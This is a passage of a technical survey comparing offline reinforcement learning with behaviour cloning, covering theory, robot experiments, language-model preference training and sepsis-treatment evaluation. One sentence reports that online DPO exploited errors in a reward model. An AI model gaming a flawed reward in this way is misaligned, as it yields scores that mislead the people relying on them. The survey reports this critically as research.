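The advantage also shrinks when each method gets a suitable budget. Choi and colleagues chose the best budget on two of the simulated bodies and tested it on the third. The chain averaged 78.4 and TD3+BC 74.8. The chain did better on hopper, slightly less so on walker2d, and worse on halfcheetah. Its main benefit on these datasets is that it works with a wider range of settings, which helps people who can't tune by trial. The experiments did not include mazes.

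### Longer tasks and a billion recorded steps

If too little data were the only obstacle to repeated improvement, much larger datasets should remove it. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with up to a billion recorded steps per task, a thousand times the usual amount. They used four simulated tasks. In three, a robot arm rearranges eight cubes or solves one of two button puzzles, and in the fourth, a humanoid crosses a giant maze. The recordings show random moves of the kind each task needs, such as picking up a cube and putting it somewhere else, and the learner has to combine them to reach a given goal.

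None of the methods tested (cloning, IQL, contrastive RL and a method similar to TD3+BC) solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the eight cubes. Scores often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. A network 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not master them. The same algorithms solved versions with fewer objects from data collected in the same way, so poor coverage is an unlikely explanation for the failures.

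Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks, since the errors in Q-learning's targets build up from step to step. They isolated the effect with a combination lock, a row of states in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, ordinary deep Q-learning deteriorated faster than a version with 64-step targets. An $n$-step target adds up $n$ recorded rewards before it uses an estimate:

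$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^{n}\max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n},a')$$

With $n = 64$, a value needs 64 updates to travel the length of the longest lock instead of 4,096.

The drawback of longer targets is that they follow whatever the behaviour policy did within the $n$ steps. In the example with the prize, a two-step target would again value action a at 1, because nine out of ten recordings miss the prize, and the learner would go back to choosing b. Longer targets therefore allow less improvement within each stretch of $n$ steps, but they reduce the errors between stretches. On the robot tasks, this trade-off was often worthwhile, and $n$-step targets substantially improved how performance grew with data.

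Choosing actions is also harder in a long task, because the right action depends in a complicated way on a distant goal. Hierarchical methods first choose a nearer goal, then the actions that lead to it. Park and colleagues built a simple hierarchical method, SHARSA, which shortens the task for both the values and the policy. It generally reached the highest final performance and made the best use of additional data. The experiments used idealised conditions, with exact state information instead of camera images and only goals that the data covered, and they left out methods that learn a simulator. SHARSA uses SARSA to learn the values of the recorded behaviour, so the most successful method on these very long tasks shortened the task rather than repeatedly improving its policy.

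## Expert demonstrations: when offline reinforcement learning beats cloning

When the data come from an expert, most of the room for improvement disappears. There are few bad trajectories to discard and little need for stitching. If the expert is optimal and always takes the same action in the same state, the data don't even contain a second action for the rewards to compare. No policy can beat such a demonstrator, so the most an offline method can do is fall less far short of the expert than a clone does. (Even a wrong reward is enough for that in theory, since an agent that stays within optimal data acts optimally.)

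### Compounding error

A clone falls short of its expert because its own actions determine which states it encounters next. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that each example is independent of the learner's earlier predictions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that imitation breaks this assumption. For example, if a careful driver's recordings show only the middle of the lane, a clone that drifts slightly has no example of how to steer back.

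Suppose the expert earns 1 point per step, and the clone has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step. If the clone never recovers from its first mistake and earns nothing afterwards, it loses about 5 points on a task of 100 steps and about 368 on a task of 1,000 steps. Making the task ten times longer therefore makes the loss about 75 times larger. If the clone could recover immediately, it would lose only 0.1 points on the short task and 1 point on the long one.

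One remedy is DAgger, an algorithm by Ross and colleagues in which the clone acts and the expert says what to do in the states it reaches. It needs an expert during training, so it is not an offline method. Another remedy is to predict several actions at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a way to reduce compounding error in delicate robot work, and calls such cloning methods important baselines whenever the data contain strong demonstrations.

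Rewards alone don't solve the problem, because an offline learner has no more information than the clone about states missing from the data. To outperform the clone, it needs data that includes alternative actions to choose between, or a way to generalise that the clone lacks.

### From expert data to broad data

Rashidinejad and colleagues treat expert data as one end of a scale, $C^*$, which is their single-policy coefficient applied to the optimal policy. $C^*$ equals 1 when the data come from the optimal policy and rises as other behaviour makes up more of the data.

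They compare a simple form of cloning, which picks the most frequent recorded action in each state, with a learner that subtracts a count-based penalty from its value estimates. The table shows how the loss relative to the optimal policy depends on the number of samples $N$ and the number of states $S$, omitting constants, logarithmic factors and the effect of the task's length.

| Setting | Most frequent action | Pessimistic learner |
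|---|---|---|
| One state, $C^* < 2$ | shrinks exponentially with $N$ | $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ |
| One state, $C^* > 2$ | can fail completely | $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ |
| Several states, one decision | can stay at $C^*-1$ for any $N$, if $1 < C^* < 2$ | $\sqrt{S(C^*-1)/N} + S/N$ |
| Many steps, $C^*$ within about $1/N$ of 1 | not compared | $S/N$ |
| Many steps, any $C^*$ | not compared | $\sqrt{SC^*/N}$ |

With a single state, a coefficient below 2 means that the best action makes up more than half of the data. If it makes up 80%, then after 100 samples the chance that another action is more frequent is at most about two in ten billion. The best action can therefore be identified by its frequency, without the rewards, and noise in the rewards can mislead an algorithm that relies on them. As its penalty grows, the pessimistic learner also comes to pick the most frequent action, but Rashidinejad and colleagues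 prove that no single penalty strength is best for coefficients both below and above 2.

With several states, the advantage shifts to the pessimistic learner. If $C^* = 1.1$, at least 91% of the recorded actions are the best ones, but all the mistakes may fall in one state that occurs just under a tenth of the time, where they can slightly outnumber the right action. The clone then chooses the wrong action in that state however much data it has, and loses up to about 0.1 on a scale where the best action earns 1. For the pessimistic learner, with ten states and 10,000 samples, the formula gives a loss of about 0.01. In this setting its rate is the best possible for every value of $C^*$, and the algorithm doesn't require the coefficient as an input. Where the best action is much more frequent than the others, the penalties alone lead the learner to choose it, as a clone would. In other states,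 the recorded rewards can lead it to the best action even when another action is more common.

For tasks with many steps, a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds. Apart from the effect of the task's length, the proven rate is essentially the best possible when $C^*$ is almost exactly 1 or clearly above it. In between, the upper bound contains $C^*$ and the lower bound contains $C^*-1$, which is much smaller when the data is nearly expert. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that the learner achieves the better rate there too, but they could show it only for a small three-step example. The general case is harder because each comparison between actions also depends on the estimated value of the next state, so a small penalty is no longer enough to ensure that the learner chooses a frequent action.

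### Bounds for cloning and offline learning

Kumar and colleagues, in their 2022 comparison of offline reinforcement learning with cloning, extend this analysis to many-step tasks in which no trajectory can return more than 1. A robot that either succeeds or fails once per attempt is an example. Their clone copies the recorded proportions of actions and acts at random in states it has never seen. Its expected loss relative to the optimal policy is at most about

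$$\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|\mathcal S|H\iota}{N}$$

and the loss of a pessimistic learner is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal S|H\iota}{N}} + \frac{C^*|\mathcal S|H\iota}{N}$$

Here $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, $N$ is the number of recorded steps, $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective length of the task, and $\iota$ stands for logarithmic factors. The clone's first term is the loss from copying suboptimal actions, which more data does not reduce. Its second term is the loss from reaching states missing from the data, which shrinks as $N$ grows. Both of the pessimistic learner's terms shrink as $N$ grows, but the first shrinks slowly because of the square root.

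With 1,000 states, an effective length of 100 and a million recorded steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds at $C^* = 1$ are 0.10 for the clone and 0.42 for the pessimistic learner. At $C^* = 1.01$, they are 0.60 and 0.42, so a very small departure from optimal data is enough to reverse the order. But these are worst-case bounds, and the method with the larger bound may still do better on a given task.

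At $C^* = 1$, Kumar and colleagues prove that every offline algorithm has some task on which it loses at least about $|\mathcal S|H/N$. The clone already achieves this up to logarithms, so nothing can improve on it without further assumptions. But they argue that real data rarely satisfy this condition, because people make occasional mistakes and some experts act partly at random. Even with a perfect expert, the coefficient exceeds 1 if the robot starts from different positions in use than in the recordings.

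### Critical states

For data that are nearly but not exactly optimal, Kumar and colleagues suggest that the advantage of offline learning depends on how often the choice of action matters. They call the few states that demand a particular action critical states. A robot arm can reach an object by many routes, but it has to be careful when it closes its gripper. A vehicle can cross a wide hall along many lines, but it has to aim precisely at a narrow door.

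Formally, a state is non-critical if a large set of its actions have optimal values within $\varepsilon/H$ of the best, while the remaining actions are worse by a clear margin $\Delta$. The learner then only has to use the rewards to tell the two groups apart, and it can choose any action in the better group.

Suppose a route has 99 non-critical states with ten actions each, eight good and two bad, and any bad action ruins the attempt. If the demonstrator takes a bad action 1% of the time, a clone that samples actions in the recorded proportions gets through all 99 states only 37% of the time. An offline learner that identifies at least one good action per state always gets through. If every state has only one safe action, as on the edge of a cliff, the learner must identify that exact action.

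Kumar and colleagues prove a version of this for a method that constrains the policy to well-covered actions. If every policy spends at most $1/H$ of its time in critical states, or about one step per attempt, the method's loss is no greater than the clone's, up to constants. However, they assume that the data include every action some minimum number of times in every state. A deterministic expert can't supply such data, so the result applies to experts who vary their actions.

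### Noisy data in place of expert data

Kumar and colleagues also make the stronger claim that offline learning from noisy data can beat cloning from the same amount of expert data. If an expert never makes a mistake, the demonstrations don't show how to recover from one. A noisy demonstrator makes repeated mistakes, and the rewards show which of the following actions corrected them and which made things worse.

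The corresponding theorem requires good coverage of the best policy's path. Every state-action pair that makes up at least a share $b/H$ of the optimal policy's steps must make up at least a share $b$ of the data. If $x$ stands for $H/(bN)$, the learner's loss is then at most about

$$x + \sqrt{x} + \sqrt{b} + |\mathcal S|\,C^*/N$$

apart from logarithms.

Kumar and colleagues choose $b \approx \sqrt H/N$ and conclude that the loss grows with $\sqrt H$, compared with $H$ for a clone of the expert. But at that value of $b$, the bound is roughly $\sqrt H$ regardless of the dataset's size. Returns can't exceed 1 here, so the bound guarantees nothing.

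Larger values of $b$ give a useful bound. With a million steps, 1,000 states, $C^* = 2$ and $b = \sqrt{H/N}$, the offline learner's bound is about 0.21 at $H = 100$ and 0.39 at $H = 1{,}000$. The clone's bound on expert data is 0.10 at $H = 100$ and 1.0 at $H = 1{,}000$. The offline learner therefore has the better guarantee on the longer task, but the coverage condition is hard to meet. At $H = 1{,}000$, $b$ is about 0.03, and no more than about 30 state-action pairs can each make up 3% of a dataset, so the optimal policy would have to spend nearly all its time on those pairs.

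### Experiments with three kinds of expert

Kumar and colleagues first tested the theory on ten-by-ten grids with different numbers of critical states. Cloning did best when the data came from the optimal policy and the starting positions matched, but the offline methods did much better when the starting positions differed, even with an optimal demonstrator. The offline methods' lead over cloning also grew as the researchers mixed in more random data.

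They then compared CQL with cloning on larger tasks. Hand-written programs supplied the demonstrations for AntMaze and for a simulated robot arm that uses camera images to handle objects and drawers. The demonstrations for the Adroit hand came from people, and those for seven Atari games came from policies trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives some of the scores in percent, averaged over three training runs.

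| Task | Demonstrator | Clone | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium AntMaze | program | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 |
| medium AntMaze, varied starts | program | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 |
| large AntMaze | program | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| open and grasp | program | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 |
| close, open and grasp | program | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 |
| pick, place, open and grasp | program | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 |
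| hammer a nail | person | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| open a door | person | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 |
| turn a pen | person | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 |

Tuning made a large difference, and without it CQL usually did worse than the clone. Kumar and colleagues adjusted the network according to how the learned values behaved during training. When the values became extremely negative, they took this as a sign of overfitting and randomly switched off 40% of the network's units during training. When the values looked stable, they used a different technique to let the network represent more detail. None of this required trials in the simulator. They also tuned the clone and reported its best checkpoint, which favours the clone.

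The clearest gains were on the robot-arm tasks with programmed demonstrators. On the human demonstrations, tuned CQL did better than cloning on two tasks and worse on one, but the differences were about the size of the reported uncertainty. On a fourth human task, moving a ball to a target, every method scored zero. On the Atari games, tuned CQL beat a clone of the same expert data.

Noisy data made the gains on the robot arm much larger. CQL scored 92.4, 90.3 and 85.7 on the three arm tasks, in the order of the table, when trained on recordings that included failed attempts by a noisy version of the program. On Atari, CQL trained on data from earlier stages of the expert's training also did much better than a clone trained on expert data. A method with a single step of policy improvement fell well short of CQL on the noisy Atari data, even though the researchers tuned it with trials in the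 games.

For the robot arm, changing the data mattered more than changing the algorithm. On the longest task, switching from cloning to CQL raised the score by 9 points, and switching CQL from expert to noisy data raised it by another 62. Kumar and colleagues' table for these tasks doesn't include a clone trained on the noisy data, so we can't tell from it how much of the 62-point gain required reinforcement learning. If the noisy program corrected its own errors, a clone could have learned some of those corrections too.

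### When a clone's error does not grow with the horizon

The usual argument from compounding error makes cloning look worse on long tasks than it has to be. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the loss need not grow faster than the total reward at stake. Their clone minimises the log loss, a standard training objective that rewards the network for giving high probability to the recorded actions. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its shortfall is at most

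$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert, who need not be optimal. $R$ is the largest possible return, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories. The length $H$ doesn't appear. If a task pays up to 1 at every step, then $R = H$ and the loss can grow linearly with $H$, but not quadratically.

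For a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the bound is about 14% of the maximum return, whether the task has a hundred steps or ten thousand.

The proof counts whole trajectories instead of single steps. An error rate of 0.1% per step could mean that nearly every run of 1,000 steps contains a mistake or two, or that one run in 1,000 is wrong throughout. The older analysis allows for the first case, in which most runs fail. Foster and colleagues bound the share of runs in which the clone ever departs from the expert. This share is the same whether it is measured on the expert's states or the clone's, because the two follow the same path until they first disagree. A clone that disagrees with the expert in 2% of runs can lose at most 2% of the maximum return, even if it never recovers.

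The result depends on using the same network at every step. If each step had a separately learned policy, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with the length of the task and the quadratic growth would return. With a shared network, even querying the expert during training can't improve the guarantee in general, although it can help on particular problems.

Randomness in the expert makes cloning harder. The main term of the bound then becomes

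$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

up to a constant, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect the return. Halving this term takes four times as many demonstrations, while halving the loss for a deterministic expert takes only twice as many. If every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length.

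Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training experts, recording them for different lengths of time, and training clones with the same network design. With rewards scaled to keep the expert's return at about 1, the loss did not depend on the length on walker2d and fell slightly with it on the Atari game Beamrider. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, the loss grew with the length, apparently because longer sequences require a more complicated expert. The walker2d expert was deterministic by design, and the clones could represent their experts exactly. If a clone can't do so, its loss may grow with the length.

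These results contradict less of Kumar and colleagues' theory than they seem to, because Kumar and colleagues measure data by the number of steps, $N$, while Foster and colleagues use the number of trajectories, $n$. If each trajectory has about $H$ steps, then $N \approx nH$, and Kumar and colleagues' bound of $|\mathcal S|H/N$ for cloning an optimal expert becomes $|\mathcal S|/n$. Foster and colleagues get the same bound, apart from logarithms, for a table of states and a maximum return of 1. In the example above, the clone's bound rose from 0.10 to 1.0 because a million steps make 10,000 short demonstrations but only 1,000 long ones. The bound would not have risen if the number of demonstrations had stayed the same.

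This weakens the claim that long tasks in themselves favour offline learning over cloning an expert. Foster and colleagues compare the clone with its own expert and use no rewards, so their results don't address the other possible advantages of offline learning, such as improving on an imperfect demonstrator, coping with new starting positions, or making better use of noisy data.

### Human demonstrations in simulation

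Unlike programs and trained networks, people may act on what they remember as well as what they see, and different people solve the same task differently. These differences matter to both cloning and offline reinforcement learning. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared six algorithms on simulated robot-arm tasks, with a reward only for completing the task. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations per task, and for most tasks six operators of varying skill recorded another 300. The two easiest tasks also had recordings from successive stages of a reinforcement learning agent's training.

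The table gives some of the success rates in percent. The clone with memory uses a recurrent network, which carries forward information from earlier steps. BCQ is an offline method that considers only actions similar to the recorded ones.

| Task and demonstrator | Clone | Clone with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lift a cube, trained agent | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 |
| move a can, trained agent | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
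| move a can, one operator | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 |
| place a nut on a rod, one operator | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| place a nut on a rod, six operators | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| pass a hammer between arms, one operator | 17.3 | 71.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| assemble a frame and hang a tool, one operator | 29.3 | 19.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

BCQ did best of these four on the trained agent's data, but the order reversed on human data. Memory accounts for much of the best clone's lead, especially on the long hammer task, though it didn't help on the frame task. The plain clone, which has no memory, still beat BCQ and CQL, which also have none, on most of the human data, so memory can't fully explain cloning's advantage there.

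On the nut task, adding weaker demonstrations helped the clone with memory but hurt the plain clone and BCQ. When the researchers added 100 demonstrations by the worst operators to 100 by the better ones, the clone with memory rose from 66.0 to 73.3, while the plain clone dropped from 58.7 to 46.7 and BCQ from 32.0 to 15.3. As with the Decision Transformer, memory may have helped the network imitate one demonstrator at a time, although the experiment did not test this directly.

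A simpler test leaves less room for other explanations. One operator recorded one success and one failure from each of 100 starting positions. In the failures, the arm threw the can out of the bin. The reward identified the better half of the data perfectly, but BCQ succeeded 44.7% of the time and CQL 6.0%, compared with 64.0% for the plain clone and 70.0% for the clone with memory. IRIS, which combines value learning with a policy that uses memory, did slightly better than the clone with memory, at 75.3%. Filtered cloning would have used the same reward to remove every failure before training, so the difficulty was in learning values from the reward.

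All these figures are for the best of many checkpoints, which Mandlekar and colleagues found by testing each one in the simulator. Choosing a checkpoint by its error on held-out data, or simply taking the last one, gave results 10% to 100% lower. (They repeated some of the cloning experiments on physical robots.)

The human results conflict with a general preference for offline reinforcement learning on near-expert data, but not with Kumar and colleagues' theorems. Those assume that the recorded state contains everything relevant and that the learner can treat each state separately, whereas a network trained on 200 human demonstrations has to generalise between states. The experimental results are also more alike than they first appear. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, untuned CQL usually did worse than the clone too, and tuned CQL did about as well as the clone on human data. Their tuning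 might raise CQL's very low scores on Mandlekar and colleagues' tasks, but neither paper tested this. Kumar and colleagues also didn't compare CQL with a clone that has memory, which would have been a stronger baseline on the Adroit data.

### Judging the data before choosing a method

Recent work treats data quality as the first thing to establish. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) argues that offline reinforcement learning suits large, possibly suboptimal datasets better than robot data, where successful demonstrations are easier to select. Its proposed method keeps the cloned policy and estimates that policy's action values to guide later training on the robot.

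Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or not?*, varied the balance between cloning and value maximisation in TD3+BC, trying 12 settings on the D4RL running tasks. As the weight on the values increased, performance improved on lower-quality data and stayed the same or declined on high-quality data. This fits the theory, since using the values can improve little on a clone of good data, and errors in them can still make it worse.

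Someone with an unfamiliar dataset may not know how good it is, so Asadulaev and colleagues propose a score that doesn't require training a policy. They first learn the behaviour policy's action values from the data. They then pair the recorded actions with random actions in the same states and compute the cheapest way of matching the two groups, with the cost of a pair given by

$$Q^{\pi_\beta}(s,a') - \lVert a'-a\rVert^2$$

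where $a$ is the recorded action and $a'$ the random one. According to Asadulaev and colleagues, this score increases with the quality of the data. On the three running tasks it correlated strongly with the combined performance of several offline algorithms, and did so better than average rewards or average values. The increase probably comes largely from the values, because a greater distance between recorded and random actions lowers the cost.

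Computing the score takes only about 10,000 training updates on one consumer graphics card. It predicts how well offline algorithms will do on a dataset, but not how much better or worse a clone would do. It also depends on the recorded rewards and doesn't show whether the demonstrator relied on memory. For choosing between the two methods, a well-tuned clone, with memory if people made the recordings, is still the more direct comparison.

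## Results outside simulators: robots, language models and medical records

In a simulator, researchers can run the learned policy and the behaviour policy a thousand times each and compare the averages. The same comparison is slow on a real robot, and a bad policy can break something. A language model can answer new questions, but someone has to judge the answers. In medicine, researchers usually can't try the policy at all, so they estimate from old records how patients would have fared under it. Unlike a trial, which measures improvement directly, such an estimate depends on assumptions that researchers can't confirm from the records.

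### A robot arm trained on good recordings

Many D4RL datasets come from random and half-trained policies that would be unsafe to run on a physical robot. For *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022), Zhou, Ke and colleagues therefore wrote programs that performed four tabletop tasks well and recorded about 3,000 attempts. The tasks were to move a robot arm to a position, slide a heavy glass lid to a goal, lift the lid, and pick up the lid and place it on a chopping board.

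They trained clones and three offline methods: IQL, AWAC and MOREL, which learns a simulator from the data. They tested each policy on the arm, usually 12 times. An attempt's score is the highest reward it reached, up to 1 (1.15 for picking and placing). They tried several ways of representing the robot's state and actions, and the table shows the best average for each approach. The last column is for offline methods whose training data included recordings of other tasks.

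| Task | Program that made the data | Clone | Offline method, same task | Offline method, other tasks' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach | 0.960 | 0.924 | 0.925 | not tested |
| slide | 0.819 | 0.681 | 0.767 | 0.734 |
| lift | 0.948 | 0.823 | 0.880 | 0.899 |
| pick and place | 0.875 | 0.818 | 0.750 | 0.842 |

With data from the same task, IQL beat the clone at sliding and lifting but lost at picking and placing. Zhou and colleagues report that both wins are statistically significant, though the lead at lifting is small compared with the variation between attempts.

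Offline learning sometimes outperformed cloning here, but none of these policies reached the average performance of its behaviour policy, the program that generated its data. The programs were already good, so the data contained few mistakes to avoid. Zhou and colleagues found that cloning only the best trajectories did no better than cloning them all. The programs also worked through each task in stages, and a policy that receives only the current state may be unable to tell which stage it is in.

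The offline methods did better than the clone in situations that the recordings covered poorly. When Zhou and colleagues removed every sliding attempt that started in the centre of the table, the clone's score from the centre dropped from 0.791 to 0.764, while IQL stayed at 0.811. When they kept moving the goal so that the lid had to trace a shape, the clone got stuck on the circle, the square and the figure 8, while the offline methods largely completed them.

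Data from other tasks gave the clearest advantage over cloning. Zhou and colleagues recalculated the rewards in the sliding and lifting recordings as if the task had been picking and placing. IQL trained on these data scored 0.842, compared with 0.605 for a policy cloned from the same recordings and 0.601 for IQL trained on actual picking and placing. However, IQL scored 0.258 at lifting when it had only sliding data, and adding picking and placing to its sliding and lifting data lowered its lifting score from 0.863 to 0.684.

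Filtered cloning has also done well on real robots. *Real Robot Challenge 2022* (2023) describes a competition in learning dexterous manipulation from recorded data, and concludes that cloning with suitable filtering and data augmentation can outperform more complex offline algorithms.

### Gains that needed new recordings

Larger improvements on robots have come from repeatedly recording a batch of attempts, training on it offline, and using the new policy to record the next batch. $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from the company Physical Intelligence. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a two-armed robot.

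A second network estimates how many steps remain before the task succeeds, with a large penalty for failure. Suppose it estimates 600 steps now and 500 steps after the robot has acted for 50 steps. The robot has done 100 steps' worth of work in 50, so the advantage is +50. If the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, the action is labelled "Advantage: positive" in the training data. Otherwise it is labelled "Advantage: negative". The policy learns from all the actions along with their labels. When the trained policy runs on the robot, it is always given the positive label. This works like the return-conditioned policies described earlier, but the condition applies to single actions instead of whole trajectories.

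The value network learns the value of the behaviour that produced the data, so each round is one step of policy improvement. Amin and colleagues say a full Q-function could in principle do better, but their method was simple and highly reliable.

Some of the gain came from fixed data. Amin and colleagues first trained the value network and the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then fine-tuned the policy on demonstrations of each target task. They report that this worked better than fine-tuning a model trained without the offline reinforcement learning stage. They then used the fine-tuned model to start collecting new data.

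The new rounds improved performance much more. They more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on folding varied laundry and making espresso. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with no human corrections, and completions per hour rose by 50% overall. Assembling boxes took more data, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections in each round. Completions per hour fell after the first round, then rose to about twice the starting level after the second.

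Each update still used a fixed dataset, so a policy that outperforms the one that collected the latest batch is an example of successful offline learning. But unlike the demonstrations, the new batches contained the policy's own mistakes. In one test, the fine-tuned policy often folded a shirt with its collar the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or extra demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time.

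More data alone doesn't explain the improvement. On the T-shirts and shorts task, Amin and colleagues trained two other methods on the same data as the final model: advantage-weighted regression and PPO, a standard online method that they adapted to recorded data. Both struggled to improve on the fine-tuned starting model. Advantage-weighted regression succeeded reasonably often but produced a much slower policy. So how a learner uses the advantages matters on real robots, as Park and colleagues found it does in simulation.

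These are real trials, with people judging each attempt, but the baselines are all versions of the company's own models. The results show that the robot improved on its earlier performance, but not that it outperformed the people who demonstrated the tasks. Because robot time and human help contribute to such gains, *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting the number of physical interactions and the rate of human intervention alongside the success rate.

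### Scored responses from a language model

Logged responses from a language model become an offline dataset once someone scores them. The prompt is the state, the response is the action and the score is the reward. The behaviour policy is whichever model wrote the responses. (One can also treat each word as an action, with the text so far as the state, but the score usually arrives only at the end.)

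The simplest way to use such data is filtered cloning, which fine-tunes the model on its best responses. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) describes this as a form of offline reinforcement learning in which the model generates answers, a checker keeps the correct ones, and supervised training imitates those. If a model solves a type of problem 20% of the time and writes four answers to each prompt, 41% of the prompts yield no correct answer. The filter may also keep an answer that reached the right result through faulty reasoning, much as selection by return can keep a trajectory that succeeded by luck.

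Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, also learns from the worse responses. Its data are pairs in which one response is preferred to the other. For each response $y$, let $\Delta(y)$ be the logarithm of its probability under the new model minus the logarithm of its probability under the starting model. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta(y^{+}) - \Delta(y^{-})\big]\Big)$$

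where $y^+$ is the preferred response, $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Before training, both differences are zero and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the other lowers the loss to 0.63.

The loss would fall by the same amount if the preferred response became half as likely and the other one eight times less likely. The probability removed from both would go to other responses, including some that nobody has scored. Fine-tuning on the best responses has no term that pushes probability away from recorded responses, so it can't move probability outside the data in this way.

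*OffSeeker* (2026) applies DPO to research agents, which search for information over many steps. A model that had already undergone supervised training attempted each task several times, and another language model scored the attempts. Keeping only pairs in which one attempt scored higher than the other left about 21,000 pairs. *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that DPO and a variant improved reasoning, but that lengthening responses without adding meaning can destabilise training and hurt performance.

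*CroCo* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison of offline DPO, which trains on a fixed set of responses, and online DPO, which trains on responses the model generates as it changes. Both versions used the same reward model, a network trained to score responses. The offline version rose about 0.6 above the baseline within 200 steps and stayed there, while the online version remained within 0.2 of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes this to the online version exploiting errors in the reward model, which resembles the iterative error exploitation that Brandfonbrener and colleagues described. However, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), online training can discover solutions absent from the fixed data. Which effect is larger probably depends on how reliable the reward model's scores are.

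These experiments don't settle whether DPO beats fine-tuning on the best responses. A fair test would give both methods the same starting model, responses and scores. The *CroCo* experiment varies when the scoring happens. *OffSeeker* uses newly generated attempts for its DPO stage, so a gain over the earlier supervised model could come from the new data as well as the new objective. The robot experiment with weighted cloning is closer to a fair test, though on a very different task.

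Researchers can at least test the old and new language models on fresh prompts and compare their scores. A higher score means better answers only if the scorer is reliable, which is most doubtful when the same reward model both selects the training data and judges the result.

### The sepsis policy and its evidence

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors in intensive care treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they often disagree about the doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning on patient records to learn a dosing policy. They reported that the policy's estimated value was reliably higher on average than the doctors', and that mortality in a separate set of patients was lowest where the doctors' doses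 had matched the policy's.

Imperial College London announced in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that the system had analysed 96,000 US patients and had matched or improved on the doctors' decision 98% of the time. Nobody had treated a patient according to the policy, so the claimed improvements were estimates of what would have happened if doctors had followed it.

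Earlier that year, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski, 2018) had explained how such estimates can go wrong. The group used data from 19,275 patients to train sepsis policies that chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment more highly despite having hardly any data on it. This is the same overestimation problem found in ordinary Q-learning, but here it leads to dangerous treatment recommendations.

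### Importance weighting and the effective sample

Estimating a policy's value from another policy's data is called off-policy evaluation. One common method is the importance sampling mentioned earlier, which gives each patient's outcome the weight

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t|s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_\beta$ the doctors' behaviour.

Suppose doctors treat each of 100 similar patients once. They give treatment A to 80, of whom 60 survive, and treatment B to 20, of whom 18 survive. To evaluate a policy that always gives B, we weight each B patient by $1/0.2 = 5$ and each A patient by 0. The estimated survival rate is $18 \times 5/100 = 90\%$, compared with 78% under the doctors. If chance alone decided who received B, this estimate is right on average, but it uses only 20 of the 100 patients.

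As in the ten-decision task, the usable share of the data falls quickly as the number of decisions grows. If doctors agree with the policy 70% of the time at each decision, only about 1% of patients with 13 decisions receive the policy's treatment throughout, compared with 24% of patients with four. The matching patients are therefore mostly those with short stays.

Gottesman and colleagues found that an average of only 25 of their 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. With 25 equally weighted patients and a survival rate of about 79%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, which is too large to detect a realistic improvement in care.

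Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, according to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021). This method divides by the sum of the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias. With one such estimator, Gottesman and colleagues found that never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy. The only patients whose care matched this policy were those the doctors had left untreated, and most of them had not been very ill.

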